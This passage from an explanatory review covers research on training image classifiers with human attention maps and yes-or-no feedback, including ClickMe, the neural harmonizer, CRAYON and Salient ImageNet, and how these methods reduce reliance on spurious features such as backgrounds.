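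ClickMe averaged only 2.4 maps per image, so its map of any one image is noisier than in Clicktionary. Two players' maps of the same image had an average correlation of 0.58. Maps of two different images still had an average correlation of 0.18, probably because most photographs have the object near the middle.

There is little sign that ClickMe players learned to mark what helps the network, which acts as the student, instead of what helps people. The 200 most active players succeeded in 53.6% of rounds in both the first and the second half of their games. For ten images used in both ClickMe and Clicktionary, the maps from the two games had a correlation of 0.59, about the same as between two separate runs of Clicktionary.

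### Are the marked parts enough for people?

Linsley and colleagues checked the maps with 120 new participants, who saw partly hidden photographs for 400 milliseconds and had 550 milliseconds in all to decide whether each showed an animal. Half of the participants saw parts chosen using ClickMe maps, and the other half saw parts chosen using SALICON, a data set that records where people moved a mouse while looking at pictures with no particular task.

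With ClickMe maps, accuracy reached its ceiling once 40% of the important features, or 6% of the image's pixels, were visible. With SALICON maps, it reached the ceiling only when the whole image was visible. The parts that ClickMe players mark are therefore enough for quick recognition, and they differ from the parts that merely attract attention.

### Teaching an attention network where to look

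The 2018 study also used the maps for training. The researchers added attention modules to six layers of a ResNet-50. Such a module computes a multiplier for each neuron's response at each position, so it can strengthen the response to a beak and weaken the response to the water. Normally it learns these multipliers from the class labels alone. The researchers added a second term to the loss:

loss = prediction error + *λ* × sum over the six layers of the distance between attention map and human map

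They first scaled both maps to the same overall size, so that only their patterns mattered. The table shows accuracy on held-out images for networks trained from scratch on either about 329,000 image-map pairs or all of ImageNet, where 196,499 of the 1,281,167 images had maps. The agreement column is for the smaller set, and 100% means that the network's maps resemble a player's map as closely as two players' maps resemble each other.

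| Network | Agreement with people | Accuracy, smaller set | Accuracy, whole of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 43.6% | 36.3% | 71.4% |
| ResNet-50, ClickMe maps without attention modules | 31.2% | 38.7% | – |
| Attention modules, labels only | 64.2% | 46.1% | 72.7% |
| Attention modules, rectangles | 76.4% | 41.9% | 72.8% |
| Attention modules, ClickMe maps | 88.6% | 50.7% | 73.8% |

The rectangles are boxes drawn around the extent of each ClickMe map. They serve as a control because they add the same kind of term to the loss but omit the detail of what people marked. On the smaller set, they lowered accuracy by four percentage points, while the full maps raised it by almost five, so the detail matters and the gain is not just regularisation. With all of ImageNet, the gain shrank to about one point. The maps seem to help most when labelled images are scarcer, as CYBORG's results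 also suggested.

### More accurate networks agreed less with people

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel et al., 2022) used the maps to compare 84 networks. For each image, it measured the rank correlation between the network's saliency map, computed from input gradients, and the average human map. It then divided this correlation by 0.66, the correlation between the maps of two random halves of the players. A score of 100% would mean that a network's maps match human maps as well as the two halves' maps match each other.

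DenseNet-121 agreed best with the human maps, scoring 38%. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet-121, agreement fell as accuracy rose. The most accurate, ConvNeXt, classified 85.8% of ImageNet images correctly but scored 22% for agreement, the same as BagNet-33, whose accuracy was 63%. The researchers also averaged all the human maps into a single central blob and used it as the prediction for every image. Only 42 of the 84 networks scored higher than the blob.

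Fel and colleagues found the same trade-off with the Clicktionary maps. It also persisted when they shrank the ClickMe maps by factors of 4 and 16, so fine-grained noise in the gradients can't fully explain it.

Low agreement does not prove that a network relies on spurious features, because relying on a core feature that people did not mark lowers the score just as relying on a patch of background does. Fel and colleagues regard two explanations as equally likely: the newer networks may have become better than people at the task, or they may partly be exploiting shortcuts in ImageNet.

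### The neural harmonizer

The same paper introduces the neural harmonizer, a training procedure that rewards a network for having saliency maps like the human ones. For an image with a human map, it has five steps:

1. Compute the network's saliency map from the input gradients.
2. Blur and shrink both maps repeatedly, which gives a stack of ever coarser versions of each.
3. Standardise every version by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.
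4. Set all negative values to zero, so that only regions of above-average importance count.
5. Measure the distance between the two maps at each scale and add up the distances.

This sum enters the loss alongside the usual prediction error and weight decay:

loss = *λ*₁ × sum over scales of distance(network map, human map) + prediction error + *λ*₂ × sum of squared weights

If an image has no human map, the procedure omits the first term, and the network still learns to classify from the image. The researchers could therefore train on all of ImageNet even though most of its images have no map.

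An invented image with four cells in a row illustrates the middle steps. Suppose people clicked the beak four times, the neck twice and each of two water cells once. For the coarse scale, this example simply averages each pair of neighbouring cells, which leaves one bird cell and one water cell.

| Map | Beak | Neck | Water | Water | Distance, fine scale | Distance, coarse scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
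| Human clicks | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| Network A | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Network B | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 2.31 | 0 |
| Network C | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 2.31 | 1.41 |

Network A's gradients are a thousand times smaller than the click counts, but the two maps are identical after standardisation. Standardising answers Ross and colleagues' objection to rewarding sensitivity to relevant pixels, because it removes the size of the gradients and keeps only their pattern.

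Networks B and C are equally wrong at the fine scale, although B's peak is on the bird and C's is on the water. Only the coarse scale distinguishes them. Fel, Felipe and colleagues explain in *Aligning human and machine vision*, the supplement to the paper, that this distinction matters because the ClickMe maps are only approximate. A player's mouse strokes show roughly where the beak is but not its exact pixels.

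### What harmonizing changed

Fel and colleagues trained four networks this way. The clearest gains were for a vision transformer (ViT), which divides the image into patches and learns which patches to combine information from. Its agreement with people on images outside the training set rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its ImageNet accuracy rose by 4%. VGG16 and ResNet-50 also improved on both measures. EfficientNet-B0 agreed much more with people but was barely more accurate.

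The gain in accuracy is harder to interpret than the gain in agreement. The researchers confirmed that their training recipe without the harmonizer gave ResNet-50 and VGG16 no more than their published accuracy, but they did not report this check for the ViT, so part of its 4% gain may come from the recipe. They also did not report training a network on shuffled or random maps, a control that was very informative in work on visual question answering.

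The gain in agreement has a different weakness, which is that the score uses the same input gradients that the loss pushes towards the human maps. Transformers allow a second kind of map, the attention rollout, which tracks how strongly each image patch feeds into the final answer through the attention layers. Harmonizing did not improve agreement on this measure. The correlation with the ClickMe maps was 0.393 for the ordinary ViT and 0.38 for the harmonized one. Fel and colleagues call this surprising and suggest that harmonizing changes how the network combines visual information into a decision but not how it allocates attention. If so, the two kinds of map measure different things. But the result also shows that a claim of agreement with people can depend heavily on which map is used.

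A test that needs no saliency map is therefore important. Fel and colleagues showed 199 people 200 Clicktionary photographs, half of which showed animals, with between 1% and 100% of the important pixels visible against scrambled noise. As in the earlier experiment, people had 550 milliseconds to answer "animal" or "not an animal". The networks classified the same images, and the researchers counted a network's answer as "animal" if the most probable of the 1,000 ImageNet classes was an animal. They compared how quickly people's and networks' accuracy rose as more of the object appeared, after adjusting for each observer's best performance.

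Among ordinary networks, the more accurate ones again resembled people less, and the closest match was BagNet-33. The harmonized networks did not follow this trend, and the ViT departed from it most clearly. It needed to see less of the object than the ordinary ViT did to classify it well, although it had not been trained on this kind of task. This is evidence that its behaviour changed as well as its maps. However, the visible pixels were the ones people had marked in Clicktionary, so the test favours a network trained on similar marks. The test also does not put objects on misleading backgrounds, as the Waterbirds test set does, so it does not measure how much harmonizing reduces reliance on spurious features.

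### Newer models and recordings from monkeys

*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) extended the comparison to hundreds of newer networks and to neural data. Agreement with the ClickMe maps rose with accuracy up to a ResNet-50 with adversarial training (training on images with small changes designed to mislead the network). This ResNet-50 captured about 50% of the variance in the human maps. Agreement dropped steeply among more accurate networks.

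The neural data come from the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the monkey visual system important for recognising objects. The usual method fits a linear model that predicts each neuron's response to an image from the responses of a network's units, then tests the model on new images. In Brain-Score, a public benchmark of this kind, more accurate networks predicted the neurons better up to about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, where they explained roughly half of the neural variance, but scores declined beyond that point. A second set of recordings, in which monkeys looked at different places in natural photographs, showed a similar reversal. Of the networks in this comparison, 111 classified images about as accurately as people and four did better. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, predicted the neurons no better than MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019.

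The researchers then looked for design choices that could explain the differences. Among the less accurate networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy and more training data predicted the neurons better. Among the more accurate ones, the number of weights, the variety of training data and the type of architecture made no detectable difference. But according to Linsley, Feng and Serre, harmonized networks predict inferotemporal neurons significantly better, and the image changes that mislead them are more like those that affect people.

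It is less certain whether brain agreement declines or only stops improving. The falling trend lines follow the best-scoring networks at each level of accuracy, and those networks differ in many ways. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) fits curves relating agreement to the resources used in training, using eight sets of brain data from monkeys and people. Agreement improved with more training but levelled off, and additional images helped more than additional weights. A plateau therefore looks better supported than a general decline, at least for brain data. In either case, scale alone is unlikely to close the gap.

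Changing the training objective can also raise agreement with people, without using human maps. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) kept the architecture and data fixed and varied the objective from only predicting labels from images to only learning which images are probable. A mixture of the two always gave the best agreement, on ClickMe and on five other comparisons with people. The study, which Serre also co-authored, suggests that some of the mismatch comes from training networks only to predict labels.

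### Robust classifiers still categorise differently

The model that best matched the ClickMe maps in the 2025 comparison had adversarial training. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether robustness brings human-like vision, using images designed to make robust classifiers disagree.

Researchers tested four adversarially trained classifiers two at a time. For each pair, a search program adjusted the inputs of an image generator until the two classifiers confidently gave different labels, such as "lion" and "race car". This produced 1,008 images. Sixty people chose between the two labels, with ten judgments per image.

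On the images designed to expose it, each classifier matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The majority vote of the other participants matched a person's choices between 85.0% and 86.8% of the time. The two classifiers in a pair always gave opposite answers, so each person's choice matched exactly one of them, and the average over the four classifiers had to be 50%. An individual classifier could still have scored higher. In a simulation, Reznik and colleagues showed that one whose category boundaries matched people's would have scored about 86%, and the others would have scored lower. They found that none of the four was closer to people than its rivals, even on images that all ten participants had labelled the same way.

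The researchers also tested 17 other robust classifiers that had played no part in making the images, which avoids this constraint. These classifiers agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. More robust classifiers did not tend to agree more closely with participants. The images are deliberately difficult, so the gap is probably smaller on everyday photographs. The study covers only one standard definition of robustness. It includes no harmonized networks, and it is unknown whether training on human maps would narrow this gap in categorisation.

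### Larger models and the supply of maps

Fel and colleagues state two main limits of their work. It covers only object recognition on ImageNet, and networks trained for other tasks, such as outlining objects, might already agree more with people. They also did not harmonize any of the largest models, such as CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 and trained to match images with captions. Training CLIP took a massive investment, and they warn that harmonizing it might require more maps than ClickMe has collected.

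The supply of maps has probably grown since. *Training AI to see more like humans*, an undated article from the US National Science Foundation, which helps fund the project, reports thousands of players and tens of millions of interactions with the game's website. However, nobody seems to have published a harmonized model as large as CLIP. Later researchers have used smaller models, replaced the human maps, or, as in *Shifting Attention to You* (2025), fine-tuned CLIP on human judgments of similarity instead of location.

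The nearest follow-up, *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (Knights, 2026), fine-tuned only the attention weights of a vision transformer, Google's ViT-B/16, on the SALICON maps. The tuned model's attention rollouts matched the human maps better than before on all five measures, and better than those of a control model trained on the same maps assigned to the wrong images. Accuracy stayed the same on ordinary and corrupted ImageNet photographs and on ObjectNet, a harder test set.

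Tuning had modest effects on what the model attends to. Measured by attention density, people favored living things over other objects by 0.077. Tuning raised the model's preference from 0.021 to 0.029, but tuning on mismatched maps raised it to 0.025, about half of the change. The same procedure failed on a ResNet-50, whose accuracy fell from 80.3% to 68.7% and whose correlation with the human maps fell from 0.39 to 0.11. Knights attributes the difference between the two models to the transformer's separate attention weights. That can't be the full explanation, since the harmonizer improved a ResNet-50 by training it on labels and human maps together.

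Knights moved the attention rollouts towards human maps without improving accuracy, while the harmonizer moved the input gradients towards human maps and raised accuracy without improving the rollouts. The human maps also differed, since Knights used SALICON, which records what attracts attention, and the harmonizer used ClickMe, which records what identifies the object. The two experiments therefore do not show which kind of saliency map is better to train on.

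Another model can produce the maps without any human marking. *Learning to Look* (2025) prompts a vision-language model called WeCLIP+ with a phrase such as "a photo of a digit" and trains a classifier on the map it returns. This removes the shortage of maps, but the classifier then learns where another model locates the object, not which parts people find informative. In the CYBORG experiments, automated masks helped less than human maps, and in the 2018 ClickMe study, rectangles around the marked area helped little or did harm.

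*Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis that includes the harmonizer, reports that saliency maps helped real users spot biases in simple cases but were of little use in complex ones. Fel considers two possible reasons. The models may reason too differently from people, which is the problem harmonizing addresses, or the maps may reveal too little, since they show only where a model found something. Collecting more maps would not remove this second limitation.

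## CRAYON: correcting a model with yes-or-no answers

ClickMe players had to paint over each image. In CRAYON (Correcting Reasoning with Annotations of Yes Or No), a method by Seongmin Lee and colleagues, people only answer yes or no, because a saliency map already outlines the part of the image that influenced a trained classifier. They say whether that is the right part for the classifier to use.

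### How an answer enters the loss

CRAYON-Attention, the main variant, starts from a classifier trained in the ordinary way. People accept or reject the classifier's Grad-CAM map for each training image. The classifier then trains for ten more passes through the data, with two extra terms in the loss.

Let *M* be the original map, which stays fixed, and *M*′ the map of the network as it changes. The method divides each map by its largest value, so the brightest cell is always 1. For one image, the extra loss is:

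after a "yes": sum over all cells of *M*′ × (1 − *M*)

after a "no": sum over all cells of *M*′ × *M*

The "yes" loss is low if the new map stays where the old one was bright. The "no" loss is low if the new map moves elsewhere. The total is:

loss = prediction error + *α* × average "yes" loss + *β* × average "no" loss

In an invented example, a map has two by two cells, with 1 at the top left, 0.5 at the top right and 0 in both bottom cells. In one photograph the bird is at the top left, so people answer "yes". In another, the top half is lake and the bird is at the bottom left, so people answer "no". The table gives the extra loss for four maps that the network might produce after further training.

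| New map | Loss after "yes" | Loss after "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Bright at top left only | 0 | 1 |
| Bright at bottom left only | 1 | 0 |
| Bright at bottom right only | 1 | 0 |

After a "yes", the map that keeps only the brightest cell has the lowest loss, so the network can drop the fainter part of an accepted highlight. After a "no", the two bottom cells are equally good, although only the left one contains the bird, because a rejection rules out one place without identifying a better one. Without the division by the largest value, the network could lower both losses by making the whole map fainter.

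### Removing neurons

CRAYON-Pruning uses feedback on neurons instead of whole images. For each of the 2,048 neurons in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50, a program finds the three training images that activate it most strongly and crops the patch responsible in each. One person judges each patch with a "yes" or "no". The researchers delete every neuron whose patches mostly get a "no", then retrain only the final layer.

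Many neurons shared patches, so 2,060 different patches were enough for the whole Waterbirds classifier. Based on the answers, the researchers deleted 1,034 of its neurons, about half. In a smile classifier, they deleted 1,871.

The two variants can be used together, but pruning has to come first because further training can change what a neuron responds to, which would make the judgments about its patches out of date.

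### The questions

Lee and colleagues recruited 5,893 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Two people judged each saliency map, and the researchers used a map only if both gave the same answer. Images with mixed answers stayed in the training set but contributed only to the prediction error. The study needed about 59,000 answers on maps and 9,700 on patches, or roughly twelve per participant.

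The classifiers were trained on three data sets. For Waterbirds, the question was "Is the strong highlight mainly on the bird?" The researchers included "mainly" so that people would not accept a highlight that merely touched the bird. A pilot study showed that a red overlay could hide the object, so participants also saw the plain photograph and a version that showed only the highlighted part clearly.

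Biased CelebA contains 20,200 training photographs of faces, and the task is to detect a smile. In 99% of the photographs, the person either has black hair and is smiling or has blond hair and is not. Here participants saw only the version with the highlighted part visible and said whether they could tell if the person was smiling.

The Backgrounds Challenge has 45,405 training photographs in nine broad classes, such as dog and wheeled vehicle. The researchers collected yes-or-no answers about whether the highlight was mainly on the object for only 4,500 images. They then tested the classifier on objects pasted onto backgrounds from random classes, and measured how much better it did when the backgrounds came from the object's own class. A large gap means the classifier relies heavily on backgrounds.

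### Results on the three data sets

On Waterbirds, attention feedback raised worst-group accuracy from 28.35% to 72.31%, and both variants together raised it to 76.04%. The table compares CRAYON with some of the twelve other methods in the study. All figures are percentages except the gap, which is in percentage points.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, mean group | Faces, worst group | Random backgrounds | Background gap |
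|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 28.35 | 72.08 | 32.60 | 78.27 | 12.99 |
| More ordinary training | 22.49 | 70.23 | 37.82 | 77.86 | 12.88 |
| CRAYON-Attention | 72.31 | 85.23 | 83.29 | 80.85 | 8.52 |
| CRAYON-Pruning | 68.97 | 83.13 | 69.51 | 78.61 | 12.18 |
| Both variants | 76.04 | 86.03 | 84.38 | 81.66 | 8.40 |
| Logit correction (no human input) | 61.65 | 80.43 | 64.98 | 74.78 | 13.35 |
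| Gradient penalty with object outlines | 53.96 | 82.29 | 42.16 | 80.08 | 10.68 |
| Bounding boxes | 66.36 | 85.85 | 33.34 | 80.82 | 9.81 |

None of these scores depends on a saliency map. Pruning helped little on the Backgrounds Challenge. Lee and colleagues point out that a pattern irrelevant to one class can be relevant to another, and deleting a neuron removes its pattern for all nine classes.

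Yes-or-no answers did better than outlines, which is surprising because outlines contain more information. Lee and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between outlines, which are 0 or 1 at every pixel, and saliency maps, which can take any value in between. That may be right, but no experiment isolates this cause. The advantage is also less uniform than they suggest. Bounding boxes gave a slightly higher mean group accuracy than CRAYON-Attention on Waterbirds, and nearly the same accuracy on random backgrounds. The advantage was largest on faces, where no outlines existed. The researchers made their own, covering the eyes and mouth, and boxes around these areas also included the cheeks and nose, where hair often falls.

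Most of the benefit came from the accepted maps. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 67.38% with only the "yes" loss and 46.57% with only the "no" loss. This may be because only a "yes" indicates where the bird is, as in the two-by-two example. The weights may also contribute, because *α* was 50 times as large as *β*.

Lee and colleagues report no control run with random answers, but regularisation is unlikely to explain the gain on Waterbirds. When Sagawa and colleagues greatly strengthened weight decay in ordinary training, worst-group accuracy fell from 60.0% to 21.3%.

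### Fewer answers and a second network

CRAYON-Attention needed only a fraction of the answers. With 500 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images annotated, worst-group accuracy was 69.69% and mean group accuracy was 83.64%. (The paper's text swaps these two numbers, but a mean cannot be lower than the worst value.) Adding the judgments on all 2,048 neurons raised the accuracies to 74.67% and 84.89%. Pruning alone needed judgments on nearly all neurons, presumably because unjudged neurons stay in the network.

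The researchers also used the ResNet-50's maps, along with people's yes-or-no answers about them, to correct ConvNeXt, a newer architecture. ConvNeXt's worst-group accuracy rose from 66.23% to 76.73% on Waterbirds and from 26.76% to 49.50% on faces. Its accuracy on random backgrounds rose from 87.18% to 89.49%. An accepted map therefore roughly records where the object is, whichever network produced it. On faces, ConvNeXt improved much less than the ResNet-50, which reached 83.29%, so the transfer was only partial.

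### What the questions take for granted

Whoever wrote "mainly on the bird" into the question had already decided that the bird should count and the background should not. The participants only reported where the highlight was. The assumption is modest, since the label "waterbird" itself refers to a bird. Nobody has to suspect the water in particular, which is an advantage over methods that need a list of spurious features. But it also means that the answers on Waterbirds and the Backgrounds Challenge contain little human judgment about which features matter.

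A program could probably supply many of these answers. *A Novel Framework for Automated Explain Vision Model Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) prompts a model to describe where a Grad-CAM map is bright and to score from 0 to 5 how well the map fits the object. *Learning to Look* replaces human maps with a vision-language model's, but its prompts for one data set name both the object ("digit") and the nuisance ("corner patch"), so there too the designer has already decided which is which.

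The question about faces left more to the participants' judgment because it did not mention the mouth. They had to use their own knowledge of what a smile looks like to decide whether the visible part was enough.

All three questions are about locations in the image, but some spurious features occupy the same location as the core feature. *Learning to Look* includes a test on coloured digits, where each digit has its own colour in training and the colours are reversed in testing. A person who saw a highlight on one of these digits would answer "yes" even if the classifier relied entirely on the colour. On this test, the gradient penalty on marked regions left accuracy at 0.1%. Training on automated maps reached 64.88%, after the researchers trimmed the maps to a thin band along the digit's outline.

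Something similar occurs in a real data set from *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*. The task is to distinguish two stages of rat ovarian follicles by the layers of cells around the egg. Follicles in the later stage are usually larger, so a classifier can do well using size alone.

### A low starting point

Lee and colleagues started with an unusually poor classifier. Their ResNet-50 had a worst-group accuracy of 28.35% on Waterbirds before correction. Kirichenko and colleagues, who also started from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, got 74.9% with ordinary training. That is higher than CRAYON-Attention's score and about the same as the score for the two variants used together, which varied by about three points between runs.

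Differences of this size can come from training settings alone. When Kirichenko and colleagues increased weight decay tenfold, their network's worst-group accuracy dropped from 74.9% to 24.1%.

Rival methods also did much worse in the CRAYON study than in earlier publications. Just Train Twice, which gives extra weight to training images that a first model gets wrong, fell from a published worst-group accuracy of 86.7% to 46.88%. Correct-n-Contrast, which also looks for the exceptions among a first model's mistakes, fell from 88.5% to 46.98%. Both published results used validation images with background labels to choose settings. Both methods also need a first model that makes informative mistakes. Lee and colleagues note that their original classifier for faces misclassified few training images, so these methods had few mistakes to learn from.

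They cite last-layer retraining but do not compare CRAYON with it. They remark that methods of this kind run into difficulty when no data free of the spurious correlation are available. The procedure of Kirichenko and colleagues has four steps:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way and discard its final layer.
2. From held-out images with known backgrounds, take every image in the smallest group and equally many from each of the others.
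3. Fit a new final layer to their embeddings, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero.
4. Repeat this ten times with different random selections and average the weights.

The next table shows each method's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and what it needs besides class labels. Every network is a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

| Method | Worst group | Extra information |
|---|---|---|
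| Ordinary training, Lee and colleagues | 28.35% | none |
| CRAYON-Attention | 72.31% | two yes-or-no answers per training image |
| CRAYON, both variants | 76.04% | the same, and one answer per image patch |
| Ordinary training, Kirichenko and colleagues | 74.9% | none |
| Just Train Twice, published result | 86.7% | backgrounds of the validation images |
| Group DRO, published result | 91.4% | backgrounds of all training and validation images |
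| Last-layer retraining | 92.9% | backgrounds of the validation images, about 500 of them used for the new layer |

Sagawa and colleagues' Group DRO minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the worst performance, so it requires a group label for every training image.

Last-layer retraining also did well from a poor start, raising a network's worst-group accuracy from 24.1% to 88.0%. This is probably the fairest comparison with CRAYON's rise from 28.35% to 76.04%. Last-layer retraining also did far better than CRAYON-Attention with roughly the same number of images, about 500.

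However, those 500 images had to be balanced, and finding them can take the most work in practice. If waterbirds on land are as rare as in the training set, someone would have to label about 10,700 random images to find the 125 needed for a balanced set of 500. Rebalancing the training set avoids this search and still gave 90.2%, but it requires labelled validation images and a background label for every training image, compared with the two answers per image that CRAYON collected. The labeller also has to know that the background is the problem, whereas CRAYON's participants only needed to know that the bird matters.

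Last-layer retraining also depends on a good embedding. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a model on Waterbirds from random weights, last-layer retraining reached only 53.9%. CRAYON-Attention adjusts all the weights, so it could in principle help when the embedding is poor, but Lee and colleagues did not test this.

On the Backgrounds Challenge, the starting model again matters as much as the correction. Kirichenko and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet and fitted a new final layer using only the ordinary training images. The resulting model correctly classified 86% of the images with random backgrounds. CRAYON's best result was 81.66%.

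### Later work

Lee and colleagues have published their code and the participants' answers, but no independent retest of CRAYON seems to have appeared. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* describes the closest later method, which also relies on yes-or-no judgments. A program alters an image until the classifier's output changes. A teacher, who may be a person, then compares the two versions and decides whether the feature that defines the class has changed. Suppose a classifier no longer detects a smile once a copyright tag fades from the corner of the photograph. The face is still smiling, so the method adds the altered image to the training set with the label "smiling".

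This question works for size and colour as well as for location. With the follicles, mean group accuracy rose from 65.9% to 83.9%, compared with 73.3% for last-layer retraining. In most of the experiments, the teacher was another model, trained on data without the spurious correlation. A human was the teacher only in a test with synthetic squares, where the feedback improved the classifier. When the teacher answered at random, the classifier did no better than guessing, so the content of the answers matters. The method also needs a good image generator, and with some older ones it brought no improvement.

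Recent evidence on guiding attention is mixed. *CAMAL* (2026), which trains models to attend to the regions inside object outlines, reports that this mainly improved attention. Accuracy improved less, and the gains depended on the context.

Better embeddings have removed most of the fault that CRAYON corrected on Waterbirds. *A²* (Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick, 2026) fitted a simple classifier to the embeddings of DINOv2, a family of vision transformers that learn from images without labels. The classifier reached 92.8% worst-group accuracy with the largest version, without any background labels or human feedback, and 72.7% with the smallest. The paper's own method, which uses the small model's attention to choose two crops of each image and the large model to embed them, raised worst-group accuracy to 95.3%.

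The cropping, like CRAYON's question about the bird, assumes that the main object is what matters. It also benefits from how the pictures are composed, since worst-group accuracy fell by 10.6 points on birds away from the centre. Large models do not solve every such task either. On the hardest version of Spawrious, a set of dog photographs with misleading backgrounds, the largest DINOv2 model had a worst-group accuracy of 52.4%, which cropping raised to 64.6%. Cropping to the main object would probably do little for the smile classifier, because the hair and the mouth are both part of the face.

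## Judging a learned feature once for a whole class

CRAYON's pruning variant deleted rejected neurons for every class, but a person can also judge a neuron for a single class. If a neuron responds to water and helps the network recognise otters, one judgment that it is spurious for otters applies to every otter picture with water in it, including those nobody has looked at.

### Salient ImageNet

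Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient Imagenet*, applied this idea to a ResNet-50 with adversarial training. They chose such a network because its late neurons tend to respond to patterns that people can recognise. Its 2,048 late neurons are too many to judge for every class, so a program picks the five that contribute most to the class's score:

importance of neuron *j* for class *k* = *w*ⱼ × average of *φ*ⱼ

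Here *w*ⱼ is the weight that class *k* gives the neuron, and the average runs over the training images that the network assigns to the class. In an invented example for the class "drake", a male duck, a neuron for water has a weight of 0.4 and an average response of 1.5, and a neuron for green heads has a weight of 0.8 and an average response of 0.5. Their importances are 0.6 and 0.4, so water ranks first. An earlier method looked for neurons associated with the network's mistakes. Singla and Feizi did not use this approach because a network that relies on a spurious feature may make no mistakes on the training images.

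Workers on Mechanical Turk saw the five images of the class that activated the neuron most, with heatmaps of where it responded. They also saw versions of the images that a program had altered to activate the neuron even more, which exaggerates the pattern. When one heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, for example, the altered image made clear that the neuron responded to the wires. The workers were also given a definition of the class and three sample pictures. They then said whether the pattern belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background. The neuron counted as spurious for the class if at least three of its five workers chose a separate object or the background.

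The study covered five neurons for each of 232 classes, which made 1,160 tasks and required 5,800 answers. Workers judged 160 neurons in 93 classes to be spurious. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five neurons were spurious. Spurious neurons were more common in fourth and fifth place than in the top three, so a longer list would probably have included more of them.

The method depends on the neuron responding to the same thing in images that the workers did not see. For each class-neuron pair, Singla and Feizi took the 65 training images with the strongest response, about 5% of the class. Other workers compared the top five of these with the bottom five. For 152 of the 160 spurious neurons (95%), most workers said that the heatmaps highlighted the same thing. A judgment based on five images therefore usually holds for all 65, but this check does not cover the rest of the class.

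The heatmaps can then serve as masks for testing other networks. An ordinary ResNet-50 recognised 95.4% of the drakes. Adding noise to the region of any one spurious feature, such as the water, lowered this accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on a core region, such as the head, lowered it by at most 4.6. Across all classes, however, four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as on core ones.

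### Ranking images by their spurious features

Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) extended the study to all 1,000 ImageNet classes in *Spuriosity Rankings*. People judged 5,000 pairs of class and neuron and found 630 of them spurious, across 357 classes. The verdict has to apply to the pair rather than the neuron alone. For example, one neuron responds to flowers, which are core for "daisy" but spurious for "monarch butterfly". Of the spurious features, 63.8% were core for some other class.

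Wang and colleagues use the verdicts to sort the images of each class:

spuriosity of an image = average over the class's spurious neurons of (response − class mean) / class standard deviation

The ranking puts otters in rippling water at the top and otters on land at the bottom. Any classifier can then be tested without new photographs by subtracting its accuracy on the ten lowest-ranked validation images of each class from its accuracy on the ten highest-ranked. All 89 models tested did worse on the low-ranked images, by 10 to 30 percentage points. The gap varied much more between classes than between models, and different models tended to have large gaps on the same classes (average correlation 0.69). Wang and colleagues conclude that the training data matter more than the training method. Low-ranked images may also be harder for other reasons, such as an unusual pose or a small object,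 so the gap is not a pure measure of reliance on the spurious feature.

In 15.7% of the classes, models were instead less accurate when the spurious feature was prominent. For "car wheel", the spurious feature is the body of the car, and models were on average 54.2 points less accurate when it was prominent. The car body is a core feature of several other classes, so models become more likely to predict those.

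The researchers corrected each model by further training only its final layer on the 100 lowest-ranked training images from each of the 357 classes, stopping once the gap fell below five points. In five models, this narrowed the gap by 10 to 20 points and lowered overall accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Training on 100 random images per class did not close the gap, so the ranking matters. But the corrected models did considerably worse on high-ranked images than the models tuned on random ones, so the gap narrowed partly because accuracy fell where the spurious feature used to help.

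Like last-layer retraining, this correction depends on a good embedding. Hosseini and colleagues fitted simple classifiers to the embeddings of Qwen2-VL, a newer multimodal language model, and still found gaps. They concluded that the model's image encoder is partly responsible.

### Spurious ImageNet and the bird feeder

Neuhaus and colleagues looked only for harmful spurious features, those that can trigger a class by themselves. They also judged combinations of neurons instead of single ones. For each training image of a class, they list the terms *w*₁*φ*₁, *w*₂*φ*₂ and so on that make up the class score. Principal component analysis then finds the directions in which these lists of numbers vary most from image to image. Each direction, or component, is a weighted mixture of neurons, and the score splits into their contributions:

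score of class *k* = *α*₁ + *α*₂ + … + constant

A component can pick out a subgroup of the training images. For example, about 15% of the "hummingbird" images show a bird feeder, and one component has high values for those images.

For each of the 128 components with the most variation, a program started from a plain grey image and changed it to increase the component's contribution. It kept the ten components whose images the network assigned to the class most confidently. A machine-learning researcher looked at each generated image, the five training images with the largest contribution, and Grad-CAM maps for all of them. The researcher marked a component as spurious only if the generated image showed mainly something other than the class object, the training images all contained that thing, and the maps mostly highlighted it. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of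 ImageNet. A second person checked the 337 marked components and agreed that 322 of them, in 233 classes, were spurious.

For the hummingbird component, the generated image showed a feeder and no bird. The team then found many real photographs of feeders without hummingbirds that misled four classifiers into predicting "hummingbird". Some had a bee on the feeder, and "bee" is also an ImageNet class. Similarly, graffiti was enough to produce a prediction of "freight car", and eucalyptus leaves were enough for "koala". This is stronger evidence of harm than the noise tests because the photographs are unaltered.

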